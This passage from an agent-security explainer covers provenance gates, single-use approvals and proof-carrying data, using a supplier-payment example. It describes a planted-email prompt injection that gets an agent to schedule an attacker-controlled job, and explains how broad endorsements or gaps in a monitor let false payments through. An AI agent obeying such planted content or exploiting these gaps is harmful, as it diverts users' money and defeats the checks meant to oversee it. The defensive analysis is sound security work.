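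An endorsement can also be limited to one use of a value. In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026), combining values never raises their trust. Only an explicit certificate can raise it, and the certificate applies to a particular role in a tool call. Bob could then approve a number as an invoice reference without approving it as the destination of a payment.

### An approval that works once

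*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes an attack that exploits the owner's request. An attacker emails a tip about a "daily health check" that contains the attacker's web address, and the agent saves a note about the tip. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from that email, and the agent schedules a job that contacts the attacker. The system treats the job as the owner's.

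The note carried a warning that its content was untrusted, but in 19 of 20 trials the model still created the job with the attacker's address. OpenClaw, the agent in the study, can ask for approval before running shell commands, but whether it asks depends on the tool, not on where the data came from.

Their remedy is a gate outside the model. It allows an action if every source that influenced it is trusted, or if the owner has approved that exact action. For Acme, Bob's approval might contain:

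```
digest    SHA-256 of the complete action:
            type      payment
            inputs    Bob's request, Acme's email, ...
            account   TEST-0000-4417
            amount    480 EUR
            target    bank.example
            device    Bob's laptop
nonce     TEST-NONCE-01
expires   2026-12-11 17:00
issuer    Bob
```

The nonce is a random number that the gate accepts only once. The approval has to arrive through a channel that the model cannot write to, such as an app on Bob's phone. Just before the payment, the gate computes the digest of the call it is about to make and compares it with the approved digest. It then verifies the issuer, expiry time and nonce, and records the nonce as used.

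| If the approval had no... | An attacker might... |
|---|---|
| digest | substitute another account or amount |
| nonce | repeat the payment until the approval expired |
| expiry time | use the approval after Bob had learned of the fraud |
| issuer | approve the attacker's own request |

Data without a source label counts as untrusted, and the gate refuses any action whose inputs it cannot list completely.

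Maloyan and Namiot's proof that the gate works depends on seven assumptions:

- Every read and write goes through the monitoring code.
- Only the code that receives outside data can set source labels.
- The list of inputs is complete, or the gate refuses the action.
- The model cannot send anything through the approval channel.
- The gate can verify who issued an approval.
- The record of used nonces survives restarts and prevents two simultaneous uses.
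- Nobody can find two actions with the same digest.

Their prototype implements five of the ten monitoring points they specify. They have not yet measured how well the gate works in a real deployment or how many legitimate tasks it blocks.

An approval of this kind, like APPA's, permits an action without changing any label. Acme's account number stays untrusted, so the next payment needs another approval. This becomes tedious for a regular supplier, and Bob may start approving requests without reading them. The gate only checks that the payment matches what Bob approved, so it can't detect that he approved the wrong number.

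### How one broad approval undoes the chain

To save time, Bob might approve more than one payment at once:

| Bob approves | What an attacker might gain |
|---|---|
| one payment of 480 euros to this account | 480 euros, if Bob failed to check the number |
| all payments to this account until Friday | repeated payments of any amount |
| every use of the payment tool | payments to any account |
| everything in `new_accounts.csv` as trusted | every false number in the file |
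| everything from the vendor table as trusted | every false number that anyone adds later |

Suppose `new_accounts.csv` lists 40 suppliers and Bob phones only one before endorsing the file. The other 39 account numbers become trusted without any check. Later crossings preserve the new label, and any signatures on it are valid, so the payment program cannot tell them from the one Bob confirmed.

Garby and colleagues observed a similar failure in tests of Randori, an agent written in their language. Randori's planner may include endorsements in its plan, but it must write them before reading any outside data. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The plan endorsed the file's text, which the attacker had replaced with a false payment request.

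Turning off endorsement blocked this attack. It also lowered the share of tasks completed when no attack was present, from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another, though the margins of error were about 20 percentage points.

### Proofs that travel with the data

Signed labels are only as reliable as the machine that signs them. *Proof-Carrying Data and Hearsay Arguments from Signature Cards* (Chiesa and Tromer, 2010) proposed attaching to each message a mathematical proof that the message and its whole history obeyed a rule.

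Suppose Alice computes y = F(x) and publishes y with a proof. Bob then computes z = G(y). Bob can use Alice's proof to produce a new proof that z = G(F(x)) without repeating her work, and a reader needs to check only Bob's proof.

In general, the system's designer writes a rule C that a program can check for a single step. The proof for each new message shows that the proofs on its inputs were valid and that this step obeyed C. For labels, C could require that:

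- the output is what an approved program produces from the listed inputs;
- the output's label is at least as strict as the join of the inputs' labels;
- any exception has a valid approval from Bob.

A payment program could then verify Acme's label without trusting the agent's machine or the database. An agent also couldn't hide the email by leaving it off the list of inputs, because C checks the computation as well as the label, and the approved program would not produce Acme's new number from the remaining inputs.

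This works only if C restricts which programs may run. Otherwise, an attacker could write a program that contains the false account number and needs no inputs. Chiesa and Tromer's example avoids this by fixing the schedule of programs in advance. A CaMeL-style agent writes a new plan for each request, so C would also have to verify where the plan came from. If the agent uses replies from a language model, it would also have to prove the model's entire computation or rely on a signature from the company that runs the model.

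*PCM* (2026) describes a similarly named system with a weaker guarantee. The proofs in its "proof-carrying messages" between agents are signed records, which are only as reliable as their signers.

*Enforcing Language Semantics Using Proof-Carrying Data* (Chong, Tromer and Vaughan, 2014) applies this technique to values that programs send to each other, so the recipient can check whether a program that obeyed the language's rules could have produced a value. For agents, those could be the rules of an interpreter that tracks labels.

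Chiesa and Tromer's proofs stay short however long the history is, and checking one is quick. Creating them takes a lot of computation, and the paper lists a practical version as future work. Each party also needs a trusted hardware token, such as a smart card, to sign the data it submits together with fresh random numbers. The proofs may also reveal information about secret inputs. Later designs use different building blocks. For example, the design in *Proof-Carrying Data without Succinct Arguments* (Bünz, Chiesa and colleagues, 2020) can use proof systems whose individual proofs are long.

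Even efficient proofs can't show that the first label was true. Acme's email enters the system from outside, so there is no earlier step for a proof to cover. In Chiesa and Tromer's example, a classifier signs each input it classifies as "non-secret", and the rule accepts the signature. If the company's email reader signs the attacker's message as trusted, every later program can follow the rules and produce a valid proof, and the money will still go to the attacker.
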